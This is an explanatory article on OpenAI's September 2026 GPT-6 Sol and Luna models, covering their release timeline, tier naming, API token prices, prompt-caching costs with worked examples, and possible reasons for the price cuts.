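# GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna: OpenAI's Cheaper Models of September 2026

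## What OpenAI released on September 22, 2026

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and operate other software. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released both on September 22, 2026. They sit below GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI had launched nineteen days earlier, and cost far less to use. OpenAI explained in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that the most demanding projects still call for Astra, but that "work happens at different scales, rhythms, and budgets".

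*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) summarises OpenAI's claims about the two models. They cost half as much as the GPT-5.6 models they followed. Sol makes about half as many mistakes as its predecessor in an internal test. On a benchmark of office work, Sol beats Claude Opus 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, at 9% of the cost per task.

When OpenAI published that last figure, Opus 5 was no longer Anthropic's newest Opus. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 the same day, and OpenAI followed "around an hour later", according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *10 posts tagged “gpt-6-astra”*. He had spent the previous day on two other launches, Grok 4.7 and MiMo v2.6, and put "a new price war" in his headline. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better*, wrote that it remained to be seen how Sol compared with Opus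 5.5.

### Tokens, effort, agents and harnesses

A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a model reads and writes. Developers who build a model into their own software use the API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to the model and receive answers. They pay one rate for each token they send and a higher rate for each token the model produces. ChatGPT subscribers pay a flat fee instead, so a cut in API prices affects them only indirectly.

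The reasoning effort setting, which ranges from none or low up to xhigh and max, controls how much a model works on a problem before it answers. The customer pays for the tokens this work uses. When GPT-5.6 came out in July, Willison had its three models draw a pelican riding a bicycle at each of six effort settings. The cheapest drawing, from Luna with no reasoning, cost 0.71 cents. The most expensive, from Sol at max, cost 48.55 cents, about 68 times as much. At the prices OpenAI had announced in June, a Sol token cost five times as much as a Luna token. The remaining factor of nearly fourteen came from the number of tokens used, which a price list doesn't show.

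An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Each step adds tokens, so long tasks become expensive. *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports, citing OpenAI, that the median researcher at the company used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at API prices, and that researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At that rate, a cheaper tier matters even to people who could use the flagship model.

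A model's harness is the software that gives it tools and instructions during a job or a test, and the choice of harness can change results a great deal. Willison reported that Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with the test's default one. OpenAI's harness kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, so that the model could reuse earlier work. The run with OpenAI's harness cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the default.

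ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. OpenAI compared Sol with Opus 5 on another benchmark, AutomationBench, which tests office work. In it, agents use 47 tools to complete business workflows in departments from sales to finance. A benchmark score applies to a specific model, effort level and harness, and may change if any of them changes.

### How Sol went from flagship to middle tier

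OpenAI introduced the names Sol and Luna with GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, less than three months before it released GPT-6 Sol. In March it was still using "mini" and "nano" for its cheaper models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 on March 5, and GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano on March 17. OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the number is a model's generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are "durable capability tiers that can advance on their own cadence". A tier is a model's place in its maker's range by capability and price.

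Sol was the flagship of GPT-5.6, Terra the balanced model for everyday work, and Luna the fast and affordable one. *GPT-5.6 Sol*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, says Sol roughly corresponds to the earlier models with no suffix, such as plain GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* says Luna roughly corresponds to nano. By elimination, Terra takes the place of mini.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in two stages. At the US government's request, it first gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had told officials about. It released the model to the public thirteen days later, on July 9.

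The first report of a model above Sol came three weeks later, on August 1. The Information, quoted in *GPT 6*, a running log of news about the model, wrote that OpenAI was preparing a new class called Astra alongside Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI had not yet decided whether Astra would start a sixth generation or join the fifth, perhaps as GPT-5.7. The generation number is therefore partly a naming decision, and the step from 5.6 to 6 does not measure how much the models improved.

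OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Axios covered it that day in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.) It too went first to a limited set of organisations. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised the model to paying ChatGPT users, API customers and users of Amazon's cloud service over the following days. OpenAI completed the range with Sol and Luna on September 22.

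| Model | Release | Place in its generation at launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 (limited preview), July 9 (general) | Top |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | June 26 (limited preview), July 9 (general) | Middle |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | June 26 (limited preview), July 9 (general) | Bottom |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Top |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 22 | Middle |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Bottom |

In July, Sol was the best general model OpenAI sold, but by late September it was second to Astra. OpenAI's comparisons of GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol, including its tests of factual mistakes and of alignment, are therefore fair as comparisons of successive products in one tier, but they don't compare successive top models. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that both new models improve on their GPT-5.6 namesakes in benchmarks but are less powerful than Astra. Although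 Sol became cheaper, the top of OpenAI's range did not become cheaper per token. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, acknowledges that Astra's token price is higher than that of earlier models, although by OpenAI's own estimate Astra cost less per task in several evaluations.

GPT-6 had no Terra at launch. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on October 26, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software support periods. OpenAI had written in June that the tiers could advance separately, and GPT-6 was the first generation in which they did.

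### What the models are for and how OpenAI trained them

*Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, which OpenAI published a week after the launch, calls Astra "our most intelligent model for the best results" and says Luna is for "fast and efficient everyday work at scale". OpenAI's developer guide recommends Luna for "focused, high-volume tasks" and labels the Sol tier, which by then meant GPT-6.1 Sol, "Balanced speed, cost, and intelligence".

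According to Franzen, Sol is for complex work that programmers and office workers do repeatedly, such as building features, reviewing code, debugging and analysing data. Luna is for large numbers of tightly defined jobs, such as summarising documents, extracting facts from them and answering simple questions. Astra remains the model for projects with many parts and for harder scientific and mathematical problems.

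The tiers overlap because performance also depends on the effort setting. Pogorelec reported that, in OpenAI's results on AutomationBench, Sol at xhigh effort outperformed Astra, the higher tier, at low effort. Developers therefore choose a model and an effort setting together.

OpenAI disclosed little about how it made Sol and Luna beyond saying that it trained them "with similar methods as GPT‑6 Astra". It said this gave the "faster, more affordable models" Astra's advances in professional work, factuality, coding, computer use and alignment, which is the degree to which a model acts as its developers and users intend. For Astra, OpenAI credited research in pre-training, in which a model learns by predicting text; reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score; and alignment. The "similar methods" are presumably versions of the same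 three.

This makes Sol and Luna more than GPT-5.6 models with a new label and a lower price. It also gives some reason to expect the cheaper models to share Astra's good and bad behaviors, though only testing them can show whether they do. But "similar" is vague. The models may or may not share Astra's architecture (the layout of the network), and the word doesn't indicate how much computing power or data went into each model.

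The phrase "similar methods" also leaves open whether OpenAI distilled Sol and Luna from Astra or trained them separately from scratch. In distillation, a developer trains one model, usually a small one, to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one. This is a common way to get good performance at low cost. OpenAI has used the term elsewhere, introducing the voice model GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini in its July 6 changelog as a "distilled reasoning model".

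News reports and users often call Sol and Luna "smaller" models. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that store what it has learned. A low price is weak evidence of small size, because a company can also cut prices by running the same model more efficiently or accepting less profit. OpenAI's own statements are better evidence. In June it quoted prices for GPT-5.6 "across three model sizes", which makes Luna smaller than Sol in that generation. *135 posts tagged “gpt”* (Willison, 2026) also quotes a statement from OpenAI whose speaker argues that size explains much of the difference in performance among language models. According to the speaker, bigger models tend to be more reliable, cost more per token and recall obscure facts better. The speaker then puts the company's models in order, "Luna < Terra < Sol < Astra".

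In context, that appears to be an order of size. The speaker may have meant performance, but the argument is that the two mostly go together. Sol is therefore probably smaller than Astra, and Luna smaller than Sol. Neither statement includes a parameter count, so the size differences are unknown.

### Specifications and first-day access

Developers call the models as `gpt-6-sol` and `gpt-6-luna`. Both accept an effort setting of "none", at which the model answers without reasoning first. Astra's lowest setting is "low", so at launch Sol was the most capable GPT-6 model that developers could run with reasoning switched off. This option suits jobs where speed matters more than care. OpenAI ran Sol at max effort in several of its launch tests.

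OpenAI offers two formats for API requests, an older one called Chat Completions and a newer one called Responses. According to OpenAI's guide, Sol and Luna can call a developer's own functions in Chat Completions only with effort set to "none". Developers building agents that reason and use tools in the same request therefore have to use Responses.

The context window is the most text, including both request and answer, that a model can process at once. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, the input alone could run to almost 700,000 words. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and the two newest models in OpenAI's *Compare models* as of December have the same window and output limit. GPT-6 Sol and Luna very probably do too, but this is inferred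 from the other models.

On the first day, subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu got both models, but only in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for carrying out tasks, and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. People on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, got only Luna, and only in the desktop app. Pogorelec reported that neither model was available in Chat, the ordinary conversation mode. OpenAI added the models to ChatGPT in phases to keep the service stable, so some subscribers had to wait for access in Work and Codex.

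The first users of Sol and Luna were therefore mostly developers and people handing tasks to agents. People who asked questions in ChatGPT's Chat on September 22 would not have used either model.

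## Token prices: what was halved, and from what level

OpenAI quotes its API rates in dollars per million tokens. It charges one rate for input (what the developer sends), another for output (what the model writes), and a third, much lower rate for cached input, which is text the service has already processed for an earlier request. OpenAI calculates the bill by multiplying the tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results.

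The table shows the standard rates on launch day. The GPT-6 figures come from OpenAI's price list of that week. The GPT-5.6 figures come from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum that lists old and new prices.

| Type of token | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $4 | $2 | $0.20 | $0.10 | $2 | $10 |
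| Cached input | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.01 | $0.20 | $1 |
| Output | $20 | $10 | $1.20 | $0.50 | $12 | $50 |

GPT-6 Sol's rates for input, cached input and output tokens are exactly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Luna's prices fell slightly more than OpenAI advertised, because its output rate fell by 58% while its input and cached-input rates halved. For each type of token, the new rates make Astra five times as expensive as Sol, and Sol twenty times as expensive as Luna.

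### The promotional baseline

OpenAI measured the 50% cut from what it called the promotional prices of GPT-5.6, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%*. Those prices were weeks old. According to a passage Willison quotes, OpenAI had announced GPT-5.6 in June at $5 for input and $30 for output on Sol, $2.50 and $15 on Terra, and $1 and $6 on Luna.

OpenAI first cut GPT-5.6 prices on July 30, by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, and left Sol's price unchanged (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Price cuts often come months after a launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), but this one came after three weeks. On August 21, OpenAI cut Sol's price by 20% on input and 33% on output.

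| Input / output | June 26 | July 30 | August 21 | GPT-6 model, September 22 | Fall since June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 | 60% / 67% |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | $2 / $12 | none at launch | |
| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 90% / 92% |

OpenAI counted Sol's half-price discount from $4 for input and $20 for output, the prices customers were actually paying on September 21. That makes the claim more useful than one counted from the June prices, which would have let OpenAI advertise 60% off Sol's input and more than 90% off Luna's output. Luna's June price would have been an especially poor baseline, since the public could buy Luna at that price only from July 9 to July 30.

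OpenAI first promised GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional rate "at least through November 21, 2026", two months after GPT-6 Sol's release. By early November it had changed this to "until November 30, 2026", which added nine days but set a definite end. The old rate of $5 for input and $30 for output would presumably then return, and anyone still using GPT-5.6 Sol would save 60% on input and 67% on output by switching to GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's July announcement set no end date for Luna's price cut, so "promotional" describes Sol's old price better than Luna's.

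Franzen reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat the new rates are permanent. That rules out a scheduled increase, though OpenAI can still change its prices. It has kept the new rates so far. Luna still cost $0.10 and $0.50 in early November. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week at the same $2 and $10, with cheaper cached input. OpenAI's late November price list also shows $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol.

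Comparing models by their place in the range gives a different answer. GPT-6 Sol is a middle model, so its counterpart in the previous generation is Terra. GPT-6 Sol's input costs the same as Terra's, and its output costs 17% less. Prices rose at the top of the range. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that independently tests AI models, calculated that Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol did at its promotional rate. For a customer who always buys OpenAI's best model, the price of a million output tokens rose from $20 to $50 in September.

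Comparing the models by name is still more useful for most buyers, provided that benchmarks show GPT-6 Sol does the same work at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. Buyers can then keep the quality they had and pay half as much per token.

### What rivals charged

At $2 and $10, GPT-6 Sol costs the same per token as Claude Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's models below Opus. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at that price as a temporary offer and made the price permanent in August. According to Franzen, Sol costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5. The two companies' top models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, have the same input and output prices, according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs.

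Other companies sold models for less than Sol. On the day of the launch, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both cost $2 for input and $6 for output, though Grok's rates doubled for prompts of more than 200,000 tokens. Google charged $0.75 and $3.75 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with prices due to double after the end of December. Z.AI, a Chinese company, charged $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.3.

Luna had been among the cheapest models from any large company since the July price cut. Willison (2026), in the blog post *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, wrote that the cut "completely changes the landscape" for cheap models. It made GPT-5.6 Luna cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Willison moved a demonstration site from the Google model to Luna. Claude Haiku 4.5, then Anthropic's cheapest current model, cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output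 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna had started at the same input price in June. GPT-6 Luna costs a tenth of Haiku 4.5's price for both input and output.

Franzen's price table lists two models below Luna. A "Contributor" version of Meta's Muse Spark cost $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash cost $0.14 and $0.28. Franzen ordered the models by the sum of their input and output prices, which assumes that a job uses equal amounts of both, and few jobs do. Luna is cheaper than MiMo-V2.6-Flash when a job uses more than 5.5 input tokens per output token. A program that summarises documents may read fifty tokens for each one it writes, so Luna would usually be cheaper for summaries. The Muse Spark version is cheaper than Luna for any mix of input and output, because its input price is the same and its output price is lower.

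These comparisons are approximate. Models split text into tokens differently, so the same page can take more tokens in one model than in another. Models also use different numbers of tokens to do the same job.

### How prompt caching works

For an agent, the cached input price may be the most important one on the list. An agent makes a series of requests, and each request usually repeats the whole conversation so far, including the instructions, the tool descriptions, and the model's earlier steps and their results. Without caching, the developer pays the full input price for all of this text every time.

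For each token of a prompt, a language model computes intermediate results, called key-value states, which it uses to process later tokens and write its answer. A token's states depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it, so if two prompts begin with the same 20,000 tokens, the states for those tokens are the same. Caching means storing these states so that the service can skip that part of the computation next time. OpenAI calls the shared opening a prefix. It stores the states, not the text, and does not share them between organisations.

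Suppose an agent's first request contains 20,000 tokens. The cache is empty, so the service processes the whole prompt and saves the states up to a breakpoint, which marks where the stored prefix ends. This is called a cache write. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input rate for it, or $2.50 per million tokens on Sol. The write rate replaces the normal rate.

The agent's next request repeats those 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 new ones. The service works backward through the breakpoints to find the longest stored prefix that matches, which is the original 20,000 tokens. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate to read them from the cache, or $0.20 per million on Sol. This is the 90% discount OpenAI announced. The service then processes the 2,000 new tokens and adds them to the cache at the write rate, so the third request can read 22,000. Caching only saves work on reading the prompt,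 so the model still writes a new answer each time and output costs the same.

OpenAI keeps a cached prefix eligible for the discount for at least 30 minutes, and each read restarts that period. An agent that sends a request every minute can keep its prefix eligible for hours, but one that waits 45 minutes for a person to approve its next step may have to pay for a new write. Since October 20, developers have been able to choose a minimum of 12 hours instead, with writes priced at 2.5 times the normal input rate. These periods determine what OpenAI charges, but they don't guarantee that the service reuses the stored states on every request or answers sooner.

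By default, OpenAI places a breakpoint at the end of the latest user message or tool result. This suits conversations, which grow at the end. Developers can also set their own breakpoints, with up to four cache writes per request. If they choose manual mode and set no breakpoints, OpenAI caches nothing and charges no write premium.

OpenAI had already introduced the write premium, the 30-minute minimum and manual breakpoints with GPT-5.6, and the 90% discount on reads was older still. It released a dashboard for tracking cache use on August 20 and made a diagnostic tool generally available on September 8. For GPT-6 itself, OpenAI's *Better prompt caching for GPT-6* (2026) claims a higher hit rate by default, so a larger share of input comes from the cache without any effort by the developer.

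The evidence for that claim came from GitHub, whose coding assistant Copilot runs partly on OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Rolls Out Better Prompt Caching for GPT-6* (2026) quotes Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, as saying that the company had cut the share of prompt tokens needing fresh processing by more than 50% across billions of requests. But Rodriguez was describing "the past several months", and GPT-6 had been out for only nineteen days. His statement also covers OpenAI's models in general, and some of the improvement may come from changes GitHub made to its own prompts. The statement is good evidence that caching can improve a great deal in a large product, but we can learn little from it about how much better caching works on GPT-6 than on GPT-5.6.

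### When a write pays for itself

A cache write costs a quarter more than ordinary input, and each later read saves nine-tenths of the ordinary price. A single read is therefore enough to recover the premium. If a developer sends the same prefix twice without caching, it costs twice its ordinary price. With caching, it costs 1.25 for the write and 0.10 for the read, or 1.35 in all. Over ten requests the total is 2.15 with caching and 10 without. In general, sending a prefix *n* times costs

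1.25 + 0.10 × (*n* − 1)

times its ordinary price, provided that all the later requests hit the cache.

The premium for a write is 0.25 and one read saves 0.90, so a write saves money on average if the chance of a second request reading it is above 0.25 / 0.90, or about 28%. A 12-hour write has a premium of 1.50, so it needs two reads to save money.

OpenAI does not cache prefixes of fewer than 1,024 tokens, so a longer prompt can cost less than a shorter one. A developer who sends the same 300 tokens of instructions ten times pays for 3,000 tokens. If the developer adds worked examples to bring the instructions to 1,024 tokens, they can be cached, and sending them ten times costs as much as about 2,200 tokens at the ordinary price. OpenAI calculates that, over ten requests, lengthening a prefix to 1,024 tokens saves money if the original is at least 221 tokens long. The examples may also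 improve the answers, but they save money only if the later requests hit the cache.

### What causes a cache miss

A miss occurs when the service can't reuse a prefix the developer expected it to. Any change to the prefix makes everything after the change unusable, because the states of each token depend on all the tokens before it. A program that puts the current time at the top of its instructions will miss on every request. Moving the time to the end solves the problem.

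Changing settings, as well as text, can cause a cache miss. OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* lists changes to the model, processing tier, output format, verbosity and tools, including the order of the tools, among the causes. Anyone who switches between Sol and Astra in the middle of a session therefore has to have the whole history processed again. Compaction, in which software replaces a long conversation with a summary, also causes a miss, but the shorter prompt may save more than the miss costs.

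Pogorelec reported that developers can change the reasoning effort and the available tools without breaking the cache, which is true if they use the method OpenAI prescribes. To change effort, the developer adds an update at the end of the conversation and leaves the original setting unchanged. To withdraw a tool, the developer keeps its description in the list and separately restricts which tools the model may call. A developer who edits the original effort setting or deletes the tool will still get a cache miss.

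Developers who moved to GPT-5.6 encountered another kind of cache miss. *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a bug report a developer filed in July, describes requests with a long identical opening and different endings. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna gave no discount unless the entire prompt was the same, a problem GPT-5.5 did not have. OpenAI's documentation gives the likely reason. Earlier models placed cache breakpoints at regular intervals, so one usually fell inside the shared opening. From GPT-5.6 on, the default breakpoint comes at the end of the latest message, after the part that changes.

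A developer can fix this by manually setting a breakpoint at the end of the shared text. Until then, caching can increase the bill, because OpenAI charges the write premium on each request and no cache reads offset it.

### The bill for a 30-step agent session

An example helps compare the savings from caching with those from the price cut. Suppose an agent on GPT-6 Sol starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and task details. At each of 30 steps it writes 500 tokens, and between steps a tool returns 1,500 tokens of results. Each request includes everything that came before, so the input grows by 2,000 tokens per step and reaches 78,000 at the last. In total, the developer sends 1.47 million input tokens, of which 78,000 are new and the rest are repeated from earlier requests.

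| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 1,470,000 tokens at $2.00 per million: $2.94 | none |
| Cache writes | none | 78,000 tokens at $2.50 per million: $0.195 |
| Cache reads | none | 1,392,000 tokens at $0.20 per million: $0.278 |
| Output | 15,000 tokens at $10.00 per million: $0.15 | 15,000 tokens at $10.00 per million: $0.15 |
| Total | $3.09 | $0.62 |

Caching cuts the bill by 80%, while the price cut reduces it by 50%. With good caching, the same session would cost $1.25 on GPT-5.6 Sol at its promotional rate, compared with $3.09 on GPT-6 Sol without caching. A developer who switched to the new model and lost caching would therefore pay about two and a half times as much for the session, even though the price per token is half as high.

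The example assumes that every request after the first hits the cache, so that 95% of all input tokens are cache reads. This is optimistic but plausible, since OpenAI describes a deployment of a similar agent with a hit rate above 90%, though it warns that results depend on the application. Even a single miss is expensive late in a session. If the cache fails once, at step 20, the service has to write 56,000 tokens that it would otherwise have read, which adds 13 cents, or about a fifth of the total. If a timestamp at the top of the instructions causes a miss at every step, all 1.47 million tokens are charged at the write rate and the session costs $3.83, which is 24% more than with caching switched off.

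The rates of the three GPT-6 models are in fixed ratios, so the same tokens would cost $3.12 on Astra and about 3 cents on Luna, with caching in both cases. In practice, the three models would use different numbers of tokens and would not do the job equally well.

### Long prompts, batch jobs and fast processing

The rates above apply to prompts of up to 272,000 input tokens. For longer prompts, OpenAI's launch pricing doubles the rates for input, cache reads and cache writes, and raises the output rate by half. Sol then costs $4 for input and $15 for output. The higher rates apply to the full request, not just the tokens beyond the limit, as OpenAI specifies for GPT-5.6 Sol.

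Suppose a developer sends Sol a set of contracts, without caching, and gets back a 5,000-token answer. If the contracts are 271,000 tokens long, the input costs $0.542 and the output $0.05, or about 59 cents in total. If they are 273,000 tokens long, the input costs $1.092 and the output $0.075, or about $1.17 in total. Making the prompt less than 1% longer nearly doubles the price. If the higher rate applied only to tokens over the limit, the longer request would cost 60 cents. A developer close to the limit therefore has good reason to trim the prompt, or to split it if the job allows.

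If Sol and Luna accept as much input as Astra, the surcharge would also roughly double the price of a maximum-length prompt, to $3.69 on Sol and 18 cents on Luna.

The surcharge for long prompts applied at launch, though OpenAI may since have dropped it. OpenAI's price list had separate columns for long prompts in mid-October, but they were gone by early November. The company's changelog has no entry for removing the surcharge, although it records much smaller changes.

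Batch processing, in which a developer submits many requests together and collects the results later, costs half as much. Sol's rates fall to $1 for input and $5 for output, and Luna's to $0.05 and $0.25. The cached-input rates also halve. At launch, OpenAI offered the same prices through Flex, a slower form of processing for individual requests. Batch processing suits jobs such as sorting a year of customer emails overnight, but is poorly suited to the agent in the example above, which needs each result before it can take the next step.

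Fast mode costs twice the standard price. OpenAI advertised it as running GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. GPT-6 Sol in Fast mode costs $4 and $20, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol cost at standard speed the day before the launch.

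## Why OpenAI could cut the price

A company can halve the price of a token for three reasons. It may have found a way to run the same model more cheaply. It may have accepted a thinner margin, the share of the price left after the cost of running the model. Or it may have switched to a smaller model, which needs less computation for each token. More than one reason can apply, and the price list doesn't show which. Savings in running costs usually last, but a company that has cut its margin may raise the price later to restore it.

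Franzen reported that OpenAI attributed the price cut to lower running costs from improvements in caching and inference, which means using a trained model to produce answers. This would explain the whole cut only if the improvements reduced the cost of running GPT-6 Sol and Luna by about half and OpenAI passed the savings on to customers. OpenAI has published a fair amount about how inference became cheaper, but nearly all of it concerns GPT-5.6.

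### How OpenAI made its models cheaper to run

Language models run on GPUs, specialised chips that cost about as much per hour idle as busy. The cost per token is the hourly cost divided by the number of tokens produced in that hour. If a GPU costs $3 an hour and produces a million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost $3. Better software that raises output to 1.5 million tokens an hour lowers the cost of a million tokens to $2.

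OpenAI's engineering post *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 29, 2026) describes several such improvements. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the work on them in Codex.

Load balancing spreads requests across the hardware so that some GPUs don't sit idle while others have a queue. OpenAI chooses a location for each request, then a copy of the model there, and then divides the computation among that copy's chips. Sol analysed live traffic, found imbalances that engineers had overlooked and tested new rules for distributing the work. OpenAI wrote that this "dramatically reduced" its costs but gave no figure.

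During the forward pass, the computation that predicts the next token from a text, GPUs lose time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for other chips to finish. Sol found calculations that could be done in advance, skipped or run in parallel. It also rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on the GPU. Together, these changes cut the total cost of serving the model by 20%.

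Speculative decoding reduces how often the large model has to run. Normally, the large model runs one forward pass for each token it generates. With speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. When the predictions are right, that pass produces several tokens. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, and the resulting changes made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

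Sol also tuned the settings of the serving software for different kinds of work. A long prompt with a short answer loads the hardware differently than a short prompt with a long answer. Engineers had relied on rules of thumb because there were too many combinations to test.

Better caching explains less of the September cut, because it doesn't reduce the cost of generating output, and OpenAI also halved Sol's output rate. The July post also describes changes to OpenAI's agent harness, such as a default limit of 10,000 tokens on what a tool can return. These changes lower the customer's bill by reducing the number of tokens in a task, but they don't make each token cheaper.

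### Whether the savings add up to half

Getting 15% more tokens from the same hardware lowers the cost per token by 13%. If that saving is separate from the 20%, and if it applies to the whole cost of serving, the two together reduce the cost by about 30% (0.80 × 0.87 = 0.70). Load balancing and tuning would then have to cut the remaining cost by 28% to bring the total down to half. That is possible, but OpenAI had already used these gains to justify lowering GPT-5.6 prices on July 30, when it wrote that it was "passing those gains on to customers". The September cut came on top of that one, so it needed new savings, savings OpenAI had held back, or another explanation.

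The July cuts are useful evidence because the models stayed the same, so a smaller model cannot explain the 80% cut in GPT-5.6 Luna's price. The published savings could cover Terra's 20% cut, but to cover Luna's, the remaining cost of running it would have had to fall by another 71%. Luna's June price was therefore probably far above its cost, unless the July price was below cost. OpenAI did not change Sol's price, although it had just described making Sol cheaper to run.

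OpenAI then cut Sol's price in August, as a promotion that would end in November. Savings from better kernels would last longer than that, so the end date suggests that OpenAI was giving up some margin, at least at first, to attract customers. The September prices are permanent, which fits a lasting fall in cost better.

### How much margin OpenAI had to give up

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. Those costs exclude research, OpenAI's largest expense. OpenAI's gross margin was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 33% a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Its direct costs, mostly inference, were $3.5 billion, or about 61 cents per dollar of revenue, according to 龙's *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*.

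The table shows how the margin would change if that ratio applied to GPT-5.6 Sol before the September cut and tokens that used to sell for $1.00 then sold for 50 cents.

| Fall in cost per token | Cost of those tokens | Gross margin at half price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.61 | −22% |
| 20% | $0.49 | 2% |
| 30% | $0.43 | 15% |
| 50% | $0.31 | 39% |

On these figures, OpenAI would have sold at a loss if it had cut the price without lowering its costs. A 20% cost saving would have been just enough to break even, and keeping the old margin would have required halving costs. The calculation is rough because the 39% is an average for the whole company, and ChatGPT subscriptions brought in about 60% of revenue early in the year, according to 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*. The margin on API sales of Sol may have been much higher. The 39% is also a first-quarter figure, from before GPT-5.6 and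 its price cuts, which 张 expected might squeeze the margin further.

OpenAI can also afford to sell at a loss for some time. In a July presentation, it projected that it would spend $278 billion more cash than it took in between 2026 and 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Its low prices are therefore weak evidence that its costs are low.

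OpenAI's later results don't settle why it could cut the price. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI's adjusted operating margin improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third. That margin includes research costs, so it can improve when revenue grows faster than those costs, even if OpenAI earns less on each token. GPT-6 Sol and Luna were also on sale for only the last nine days of the third quarter.

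### Pressure from competitors

Sol's prices of $2 and $10 match those of Claude Sonnet 5. Two companies with different models would be unlikely to arrive at the same pair from their costs alone, even though both are round numbers. Competition was also strong at the bottom of the range, where Meta, Google and several Chinese companies sold cheap models. In Franzen's comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output at off-peak hours for its V4.1-Flash. GPT-5.6 Luna cost more than that for both, and GPT-6 Luna costs less for both. The launch of Claude Opus 5.5 an hour before Sol's is weaker evidence of competitive pressure, because OpenAI must have planned its release well before then, although it can change a price in an hour.

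Journalists and analysts had seen the same pressure behind the July cuts. Axios reported both OpenAI's efficiency gains and competition from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* took the cuts as a sign that businesses would no longer accept inflated token costs. In November, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) listed "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons OpenAI had regained momentum after falling behind Anthropic by some measures. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report on the same results, explained the cuts as a way to win business customers. Citing the Wall Street Journal, it added that some companies had come to OpenAI for a cheaper alternative to Claude.

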